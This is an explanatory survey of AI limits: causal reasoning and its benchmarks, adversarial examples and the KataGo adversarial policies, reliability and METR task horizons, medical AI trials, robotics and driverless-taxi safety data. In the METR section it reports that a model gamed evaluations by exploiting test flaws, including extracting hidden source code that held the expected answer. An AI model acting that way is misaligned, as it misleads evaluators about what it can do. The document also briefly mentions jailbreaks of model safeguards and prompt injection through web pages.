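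where u stands for background factors that vary by chance. An intervention replaces one rule with a constant, such as "every patient gets A", and leaves the other rules alone. Anyone who knows all the rules and the probabilities of the background factors can calculate the answers on all three levels.

Suppose a learner has unlimited observations but doesn't know the rules. For almost every model, another model produces exactly the same observations but gives different answers about what would happen if someone intervened. Likewise, the results of every possible experiment almost never settle all the questions about what would have happened otherwise. "Almost" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, like the chance of hitting one exact point with a dart. In one exception, a variable always copies a coin flip, so experiments do settle all the questions about what would have happened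 otherwise. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) adds that observations never settle all the questions about interventions unless the learner assumes something about causes in advance.

Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented hospital to show how far the levels can diverge. The survival rate was 43 percentage points higher among patients who took a drug than among those who didn't. But if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. Treated patients had done better because doctors were giving the drug to those it would help. Of the untreated patients who died, about 2% would have lived if they had taken it, and of those who survived, about 90% would have died. No experiment could measure these last two figures directly, because nobody can treat a patient who has already died untreated.

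The theorem is sound, but it applies to people as well as machines. A person who only watched the hospital and knew nothing about medicine would be equally unable to tell causes from correlations. People overcome this limit by trying things, asking others and making assumptions about how the world works.

### What Pearl concluded about machine learning

Pearl placed deep learning on the lowest level, seeing, because it adjusts a network to fit observed data. Some researchers objected that deep learning is more than curve-fitting because it tries to avoid fitting its data too closely. Pearl replied that a system stays on the lowest level, whatever the goal of the fitting, as long as it optimises some property of the data and refers to nothing outside them. He concluded that human-level AI "cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines".

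This was a fair description of image classifiers, but never of all machine learning. Bareinboim and colleagues put supervised and unsupervised learning on the level of seeing and reinforcement learning on the level of doing, because a program that learns by acting gets data about the effects of its actions. AlphaGo, which used reinforcement learning, had already beaten Lee Sedol when Pearl wrote.

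Pearl's paper is also a poor basis for expecting general AI to take a long time. His argument supports the claim that data-fitting alone won't be enough, but he wanted to combine learning with explicit causal models. He listed seven tasks that such models could already handle, including adjusting for hidden influences and answering questions about what would have happened under different conditions. He said that giving machines causal reasoning would have been a speculative idea twenty years earlier, but no longer was. If he was right, much of the missing method already existed in 2018.

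### Why text is different from measurements

A program that sees only the 700 kidney records has only observational data. A language model may also read the medical paper that reports them, a textbook that explains why surgeons choose open surgery for large stones, and thousands of reports of randomised trials. It receives this text passively, but much of the text describes the effects of actions. The theorem limits what anyone can infer from observations of patients, but it doesn't stop a learner from picking up a causal fact that somebody else discovered and wrote down.

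Pearl has accepted this. In 2023 his co-author Dana Mackenzie asked him whether AI programs were still on the lowest level, as the two had written five years before. Pearl answered that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and text may contain information on the higher levels (Mackenzie, 2023, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*). He had tried ChatGPT on an example from their book, in which two riflemen shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal. He asked what would have happened if one of them had held his fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT correctly answered that the other would still have killed the prisoner.

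Pearl cautioned that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would have to start from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure. He also put reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths", arguing that a program that has tried two chess moves can infer nothing about a third, or about the effect of combining actions. That claim is too strong. DeepMind's MuZero could choose between moves it had not yet tried in a position by planning with its learned predictions. It did this without the kind of explicit causal model Pearl said was necessary.

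*at 87 pearl is still able to change his mind*, a post on LessWrong, welcomes the concession and argues further that a learner can pick up causality from records of people's knowledge, decisions, actions and results, from its own actions, or from abstract descriptions of how causes work. One commenter suggests Pearl would still insist on an innate ability to represent causes. In the interview, he did say that people are born with a template that they keep updating. Even if he is right about people, pretraining might give a network something similar.

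His original worry still has some mathematical support. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs families of systems with n variables in which a very short description covers everything an observer could see, but the number of bits needed to describe the effects of interventions grows with n². A program could therefore predict observations perfectly while containing almost no information about the effects of actions. But this is a worst case, and it concerns training on observations alone.

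Despite the missing causal model, Pearl told Mackenzie that he no longer felt safe about AI, because machines with general intelligence might decide to dominate the world. He thought ChatGPT had slowed progress towards such machines by drawing resources away from better methods, and wondered whether that was a blessing.

### Reciting causes and deriving them

If language models get their causal knowledge from text, they may only be repeating it. In 2023 Matej Zečević and colleagues called them "causal parrots" that recite causal facts from their training data but cannot work out new ones.

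Tests on familiar causes can't settle whether language models can tell causes from correlations. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave language models pairs of real quantities, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which influenced the other. Their best method, which used GPT-4, was right about 97% of the time, well ahead of algorithms that used only the measurements. That is useful to a scientist who needs a first guess at what causes what. But the answers are in textbooks, so a model that only repeated what it had read would do just as well.

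Zhijing Jin and colleagues tried to remove this advantage with CLadder, a test of about 10,000 questions that they also released in 2023. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a program starts from a diagram of causes and a question on one of Pearl's levels, computes the right answer, and writes a short story with probabilities and a yes-or-no question. Some stories contradict common sense and others use nonsense words, so remembered facts don't help. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports that GPT-4, reasoning step by step, answered 70% of all the questions correctly and 62% of those about what would have happened otherwise. Guessing gives about 50%.

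Current reasoning models often score above 90%, but Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, give good reasons to doubt that these scores answer the parrot objection. They generated 9,866 new questions with CLadder's program and found that the questions contain shortcuts. When a question asks whether an action raises the chance of some result, comparing the first two probabilities in the story nearly always gives the right answer. The same comparison gives the wrong answer for the kidney-stone treatments if the two probabilities are their overall success rates, so the test largely leaves out cases in which the correlation and the causal effect differ in direction.

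A random forest, a simple statistical method that doesn't model causation, scored 87% on the CLadder benchmark after training on surface features of the questions. Training on 16,000 examples raised the scores of four small language models from between 52% and 64% to above 94%. CLadder has been public since 2023, so the leading models may have learned the same shortcuts, but outsiders can't check their training data.

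Clarke and colleagues then deleted the background and the description of what causes what, which left the questions without a unique answer. The scores of five leading models fell by between 0.6 and 4.2 percentage points. On CounterBench, a newer test with similar questions, models that do well on CLadder did no better than chance.

The deletions show that a high score on CLadder doesn't require causal reasoning, but they don't show that the models can't do it. A sensible person given a story without its diagram might guess the most likely diagram and usually be right. The CounterBench result is stronger evidence that the models can't reason causally. It is also odd, because models of the same generation solve very hard mathematics, and the rules for these questions are simpler than most of that mathematics. Either way, CLadder scores are now weak evidence for causal reasoning.

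### Inferring causes from lettered variables

A second test by Jin's group leaves out the stories. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) give a model a list of correlations between two to six variables, with names such as A and B, and ask whether a causal claim follows.

Suppose there are three variables and no hidden ones. A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. A and B would be correlated if C caused both, or if one of them caused C and C caused the other. The only arrangement left is that A and B both cause C, so the claim "A directly causes C" is valid. Now suppose A and B are correlated but become independent once C is known. Then A may cause C and C cause B, or the reverse, or C may cause both, so the claim is no longer valid. Causal conclusions follow from correlations here only because the question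 rules out hidden variables and coincidences, so the test doesn't contradict the theorem.

Only about 15% of the claims are valid, so a model could be right 85% of the time by always answering no. Jin and colleagues therefore report an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's "valid" verdicts that are correct (precision) with the share of valid claims that it finds (recall):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

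The 2025 scores in the table come from Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*.

| System | F1 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 29 |
| BART, the best of 17 models without special training | 33 |
| RoBERTa, trained on similar questions | 95 |
| The same RoBERTa, with the claims reworded | 55 |
| The same RoBERTa, with the letters changed | 68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025), one prompt | 65 |
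| o3-mini (2025), one prompt | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025), four prompts | 80 |
| o3-mini (2025), four prompts | 84 |

RoBERTa fits the parrot description. A learner that had grasped the rules would answer the same way whether a variable was called A or Z. The reasoning models did much better than GPT-4 without any special training on the questions, but they were given steps to follow. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar's single prompt described the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for this kind of problem. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables, removes the links that the independences rule out, and then works out the direction of the rest. In the version with four prompts, the model carried out one stage at a time, and ordinary software passed the results of each stage to the next.

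Part of the gain over GPT-4 therefore comes from better instructions. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) had already improved the scores of five language models by leading them through the same algorithm, and the improvement held after rewording and with new variable names. So models can derive causal conclusions about things they have never read about, at least when someone tells them how. Following a known procedure is a lesser achievement than discovering one, although students also learn such procedures from other people.

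Good results on one formal test don't guarantee good results on another. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models can identify which early event caused an outcome in chains of events, such as one where one cause prevents another from acting. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking got 14 of 25 fully right. OpenAI's o3-mini got only 2, though it did best on the lettered variables. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and the marking followed one definition of a cause, so the gap may have little to do with general ability.

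These tests also leave out a large part of the problem. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder supplies all the information needed for an answer. In medicine or business, the hard part is often judging whether the evidence justifies any causal claim. Someone has to suspect that stone size matters before anyone can adjust for it.

### Agents that intervene for themselves

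An agent with tools can learn from its own interventions as well as from what others have written. If it changes one line of a program and runs the program again, it sees the effect of that change. Repeating this with other lines gives it data at the level of doing, which Pearl assumed machine learning lacked.

GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in ARC-AGI-3 is a good example of learning from interventions. It could hardly have come from reciting causal facts, because nobody had published the rules of the private games. But the games are much easier to experiment on than most of the world, because the effects of an action usually appear at once and a failed attempt does little harm. Researchers can't restart a patient or a recession, so AI systems doing research in fields like medicine and economics would still need to combine a few experiments with careful reasoning about observations.

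Models have partly overcome the stated limit on causal reasoning. They can learn about causes from text and from their own actions, as Pearl now largely accepts, and they can derive some causal conclusions about invented problems. But the best scores on the CLadder benchmark may come from shortcuts, and models that score well on it do no better than chance on a similar test.

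## Robustness and reliability

A model that passes one test of causal reasoning but fails a similar one has a more general weakness, because its skill does not carry over when the inputs change. Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs are unusual, altered or chosen to cause failure. Reliability is how often a system succeeds over repeated attempts at the same kind of task.

A system can be robust without being reliable, and vice versa. A program that answers "dog" for every photograph is perfectly robust, because it does as well on altered pictures as on ordinary ones, but it is right only when the picture shows a dog. A Go program can consistently beat professionals and still lose to a strange strategy that a beginner could counter.

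### Pictures that fool a classifier

An image classifier in effect divides all possible pictures into regions, one for each label. The border between two regions is a decision boundary. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered just enough to move it across a boundary, though people see no difference.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described the effect in deep networks. They took a picture x and a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r such that

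f(x + r) = l,

where f is the classifier and every pixel stays within its normal range. They always found one. In one set of pictures, the altered versions all became ostriches to a network of the type that had won the 2012 image contest. The average change was about 0.7% of the range from black to white.

Random changes to an image reduce a network's accuracy far less than changes designed to fool it. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still identified 51% correctly. It identified none correctly when they made changes about a sixteenth as large that were designed to fool it.

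Part of the reason is the number of pixels. Suppose the classifier's score for a label is a weighted sum of n pixel values. If someone changes every pixel by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the score, the effects add up to

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

which grows in proportion to n. Random changes mostly cancel, so their total grows only with √n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If the weights are of similar size, chosen changes therefore move the score about 390 times as far as random ones. Real networks aren't weighted sums, but over very small distances they behave much like them.

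The digit experiments also show that a more accurate network can be less robust. One very simple network misread 20% of new digits, but fooling it took more than twice as much distortion as fooling a network that misread only 1.6%.

### Whether the network has learned the concept

Marcus treated such pictures as evidence that people could not fully trust deep learning's answers. One of his examples was a 3D-printed turtle that a network classified as a rifle, a mistake he said no healthy person would make. The reasoning is that someone who knows what a turtle is still sees a turtle after an invisible change, so a network that changes its answer must have been relying on something else.

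But the mistakes are not arbitrary. Szegedy and colleagues found that pictures made to fool one network often fooled another that had trained on entirely different examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that this happens because pictures contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that do correlate with particular labels. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps it predict the label, and doesn't favor the features people would use, such as ears and tails.

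They made this exact for a classifier with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is a number computed from the picture, and it is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change δ that the rules allow:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second helps on ordinary pictures and fails under attack.

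In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that a standard network mislabelled it, then used the wrong label as the correct answer for training. A picture of a dog, changed invisibly, might be labelled a cat. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, so the invisible changes must have carried real information about cats. When they instead removed the fragile patterns from the training pictures, ordinary training produced a much more robust network.

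Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that this explanation doesn't cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful the fragile patterns are, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general representations from real features alone. People can sometimes recognise the patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the changes that fool several networks can reveal a shape such as a frog.

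These networks had learned something that predicts the label "turtle" on the kind of pictures they trained on, and the critics were right that this was not the human concept of a turtle. That is a serious defect in a system that has to recognise stop signs, but it doesn't show that better methods were far off or that a machine must share human concepts to be generally capable.

### Superhuman at Go and easy to beat

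Go is a good test of whether the problem disappears as systems improve, because the best programs are far stronger than any person and train against an opponent that plays to win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. The adversary could place stones or pass like any other player, but it could also consult a frozen copy of KataGo's network during training.

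The researchers' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this completely. The researchers then trained a new adversary, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. When KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, which can take over an hour, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

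The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before it lost the ring. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to win.

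KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary then stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair at greater length, along with two others:

| Repair | A newly trained adversary's win rate | Win rate when the program searched 65,536 positions a move |
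|---|---|---|
| More practice on positions from the attack | 92% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 90% | 42% |
| A different kind of network, trained from scratch | 78% | 78% |

The third repair replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the design behind language models, in case the convolutional design caused the flaw. The change made little difference. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the more likely cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges. In that case, KataGo's weakness is another failure to generalise beyond the training distribution.

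The repairs did make attacks harder. Retraining stopped any fixed strategy with little effort, and one late adversary won 81% of games when the defended program used a modest amount of search but only 4% when it searched eight times as much. Tseng and colleagues think that enough varied attacks might one day produce a fully robust program. The comparison with humans is also uneven, because the adversaries practised against a frozen copy of the program, and no human player faces an opponent with that advantage. Still, people can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring strategy, while KataGo lost to new versions of it after more than a year of practice on ring positions.

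These results count against the hope that scaling alone will bring robustness, and equally against the argument that superintelligence must be far off because current systems lack it. KataGo became superhuman at Go without being robust. A future system could be better than people at almost everything and still have weaknesses of this kind, which would make it more dangerous to rely on but wouldn't delay its arrival.

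### General-purpose models under pressure

General-purpose models handle unusual inputs better than they used to. In the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, for example, random names lowered the newest model's performance much less than its predecessors'. Because the names were random, however, this result doesn't show how the models would handle inputs chosen to make them fail.

Machine learning systems remain vulnerable to inputs chosen to make them fail. Tseng and colleagues listed large language models, image classifiers and Go programs as systems that fail catastrophically under attack. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that its experts had found ways past the safeguards of every system they had examined, although some newer models took them much longer. Models that act as agents are also exposed through the web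 pages and messages they read, which are written by strangers, some of whom may want to mislead them. Developers add filters, monitoring and limits on what an agent may do, which reduce the damage but do not make the network itself robust.

The criticism of robustness is standing. Defences work against known attacks, but determined attackers keep finding new ones, even in Go.

### When small errors add up

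Reliability became the subject of a separate argument as language models began to write longer answers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put it in a widely repeated form in talks in 2023. A language model writes one token at a time. Suppose every token has a small chance of taking the answer off the correct path, and the model can never get back. If each step succeeds with probability p, then

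P(all n steps succeed) = pⁿ.

If a model has a 0.99 chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps is about 0.00004. LeCun concluded that models of this type could not be fixed without a major redesign.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every mistake is permanent. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can run the program, read the error message and change the line. If it notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes, the chance that a step causes lasting damage falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c), so

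P(success) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]ⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and repairs 90% of its mistakes has a probability of about 0.90 of completing 100 steps. The formula also assumes that p, the probability of getting a step right, is constant. When no mistakes are repaired, success falls to 50% after roughly 0.69/(1 − p) steps, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task ten times as long. If ordinary training keeps reducing errors, agents can complete these longer tasks without a redesign.

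*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the growing length of tasks that models can finish mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Self-correction is easiest in programming, where a mistake often produces a visible failure. It helps much less when nothing reveals the mistake in time. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed high until almost the last moment, so more care at each move could not have prevented its loss.

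### How long a task, and how often

The best-known measurements of reliability on long tasks come from METR, a research group in Berkeley, California. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Skilled programmers and other specialists attempt the tasks, and their times on successful attempts give each task a length. Where no good measurement exists, the researchers use an estimate.
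2. A model attempts each task six times, with tools.
3. The researchers fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

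The required success rate makes an enormous difference. On the original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, at 50%. At 80% its horizon was only 27 minutes. LeCun's argument, with a constant chance of a fatal error in every minute, predicts something else. Under that assumption, the chance of completing a task of t minutes is

P(t) = 0.5^(t/289).

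Setting P(t) to 0.8 gives t = 289 × log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 93 minutes, which is more than three times the measured figure.

A curve of the type that METR fits gives odds of success of (289/t)^b, where b determines how steeply they fall. The two measured horizons imply a b of about 0.58. Calculating both predictions from these figures shows where they differ:

| Length of task for a person | Constant failure rate | Curve through the two measured horizons |
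|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 24% | 39% |
| 24 hours | 3% | 28% |

The model did worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, and the curve implies that it would do better than predicted on long ones. This pattern would arise if the model could do some tasks and not others, but not if errors accumulated minute by minute. METR describes such a mixture for GPT-5, which always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third and was inconsistent on the rest. Much of what looks like unreliability is therefore the lack of a skill, which trying again won't fix.

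The 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% horizon to someone who needs dependable work, though even 80% is a low standard. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5, released a few months later, more than doubled the 50% figure but added only two minutes to the 80% figure. METR reports that the two horizons have grown at similar rates over several years, so this comparison may partly reflect noise.

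Many jobs need 99% reliability or more. METR gives no time horizon at that level because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### The trend to 2026 and the edge of the test

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives approximate 50% horizons for successive models:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
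|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 12 hours |

GPT-5's figure is higher here than the 2 hours 17 minutes above because METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The new estimates mostly fell within the original margins of error. The horizon grew more than a thousandfold from GPT-3.5 to Opus 4.6, so compounding errors did not stop language models from taking on longer work.

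The increase was faster than even close observers expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March her prediction already seemed much too conservative to her, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

However, the latest figures are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show where it would fail. Claude Mythos Preview, added to the chart in May, reached roughly 16 hours, and METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

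Cheating made measurement even harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test instead of doing the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. An employer would count such a run as a failure regardless of its score. By September, METR (2026) was using five difficult tasks for its preliminary testing of Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

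The horizons are also limited by the tasks used to measure them, most of which concern software, machine learning or computer security. Each task is self-contained and has a result that a program can mark. The people whose times set the scale had no background knowledge of the tasks, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work and found similar growth but very different horizon lengths.

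Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and METR found that success drops substantially when evaluators judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which models managed much shorter tasks. On OpenAI's real work, the length of task that models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had implied. That is a good reason to distrust forecasts that use the chart to date superintelligence, but it doesn't restore LeCun's argument, since the length of real tasks that models could complete still grew.

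### Doctors as a test in practice

Medicine requires reliability and robustness, because patients leave things out, have several illnesses at once and don't resemble textbook cases. Etzioni's third warning sign was an AI doctor that could do the whole job, not just read medical images, which he thought machines already did with superhuman accuracy.

The most impressive results come from simulated patients. In 2025, Tao Tu and colleagues at Google reported in Nature on AMIE, a language model trained for medical conversation. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted either AMIE or one of 20 primary-care doctors by text. AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the doctors, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, including empathy. But doctors are not used to consulting by text, and actors with a script are more consistent than real patients.

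That year, Microsoft researchers led by Harsha Nori tested a system on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, in which it had to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order. At its best, it reached the right diagnosis in about 85% of cases, compared with 20% for a group of practising doctors. The doctors could not look anything up or ask a colleague, though they would in a clinic. Every case also involved a real and unusual disease, so the test couldn't measure how often the system would find a disease in someone healthy.

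In a randomised trial published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave medical scenarios to about 1,300 members of the British public. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who relied on their usual sources. Users left out important details or misread the advice, so the models' knowledge did not reliably help them.

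Studies of AI in real care have tested it in narrower roles. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits. Some of the clinicians had an AI assistant that read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the others, but their patients did not report significantly better outcomes. In a Swedish breast screening trial of more than 100,000 women, whose final results were published in 2026, radiologists with AI support had far fewer scans to read and missed no more cancers than usual, but Etzioni left out this kind of image reading.

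In January 2026, Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for common long-term conditions. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Renewing existing prescriptions is a small part of a doctor's job.

These deployments fit Brooks's claim that in most successful AI systems, a person compensates for the errors. His example is shops without checkouts, where remote workers watched videos of customers to work out what they had taken. The success rate in such cases measures how well the person and the machine perform together. In Nairobi, the clinicians interviewed the patients and could ignore a bad warning.

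Etzioni's warning sign has partly appeared. Machines can interview a cooperative patient and often diagnose better than a doctor working without help, but none of these trials gave a machine responsibility for all of a doctor's work with real patients. In a practice that sees 30 patients a day, an AI doctor that handled 99% of consultations safely would still fail about one patient every three days.

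Progress has partly answered the criticism that models are unreliable. Models now recover from many of their own errors and complete software tasks that take people hours. But the tasks they can complete are much shorter when the required success rate is higher, and in real medical care people still check the models' work.

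## Driving, handling objects and other physical work

The AI systems in those trials read notes and scans or consulted by text, and none physically examined a patient. Critics such as Etzioni and Brooks saw the same lack of physical skill throughout AI, where machines that won at Go could not cross a street or handle an unfamiliar object. When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a DeepMind employee placed its stones on the board.

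Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, points out that four-year-olds can open doors with handles they have never seen, and that a nine-year-old could carry light parcels from a van up an unfamiliar staircase and put them in a drop box. He knew of no robot that had come close to doing this, even in a laboratory.

### Why easy things are hard for machines

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already match adults at checkers and on intelligence tests, but engineers struggled to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are highly refined and people use them without noticing any effort. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels difficult, although it may need less computation. This explains why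 people misjudge which tasks are hard for machines, but it gives no estimate of how long the hard ones will take.

One practical obstacle is the lack of data on touch. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks notes that people could record and transmit speech, pictures and text long before machines learned from them. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch. He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds, but took about four times as long with her fingertips numbed. Each fingertip has about 1,000 pressure receptors, and hardly any robot training data include what they sense.

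Physical work also happens in real time. A chatbot can reason for minutes before it answers, but a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 13 metres every second. Physical mistakes can be impossible to undo, as when a robot drops a plate and breaks it.

Rare situations are another difficulty. Brooks says that a million unusual things can happen on a road. If each happens once in 10 billion miles, a car meets one of them every 10,000 miles on average, but a fleet that has driven 271 million miles has had less than a 3% chance of meeting any particular one. Collecting examples of each would take far too long. This calculation overstates the problem because many rare events call for the same response. A driver can slow down for an unfamiliar object without knowing what it is.

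### Brooks's predictions and his grades

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published predictions about driving and robots, with dates, and he has graded them every January since. For most, he gave the earliest year he thought the event could happen.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's latest comment |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city | 2021 | Had not happened by 2023, because people were helping the cars |
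| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service looks like this, eight years early, but people still help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo is unlikely to get there sooner |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | No suitable robot can handle a cluttered home with even one step |
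| A laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | 2025 | Nobody has shown one, and perhaps nobody will this decade |
| Dexterous robot hands on general sale | 2030 | Hands with jointed fingers have improved very slowly, suction grippers much faster |

Brooks concludes that his predictions held up well and were, if anything, too optimistic. They did better than those of the car and technology executives he tracks, who made 20 forecasts about self-driving. Of these, 18 were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. But a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the date given, so choosing distant dates makes a good record easier to get. The only one of his predictions that clearly might have failed concerns taxis that can stop anywhere, and Brooks does not count it as a miss because people help the cars.

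His argument has some merit, because in 2018 "self-driving" meant that a car needed no further human input. But Waymo cars carry passengers without a driver, which is the change most people were waiting for.

### How far driverless taxis have come

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has grown faster than Brooks expected in January 2026. At that time it served five US cities and had promised five more within the year. In September it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By December it had 15 markets and gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It would still have to more than triple its number of markets in a year to reach 50 cities before 2028.

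Waymo and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, have each compared the crashes of Waymo's cars with those of human drivers. The IIHS results appear in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

| | Waymo's figures | IIHS's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, from 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes counted | Any with a reported injury | Any that a person would typically report to the police |
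| All areas | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more, from a small sample |

When IIHS counted only crashes with injuries, it found 81% fewer, almost exactly Waymo's figure, so the two disagree less than it seems. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Its advantage is greatest at junctions, where it had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. Rear-end collisions fell by only about half.

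Comparing human and automated drivers takes some guesswork because people don't report every crash. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so it raises the human rate to 3.77 per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its own cars. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The company also adjusts for the streets its cars use most, but not for the time of day. IIHS had to judge from written reports which of the cars' collisions a human driver would have reported to the police. It could calculate a rate only for Waymo because other companies don't publish their mileage.

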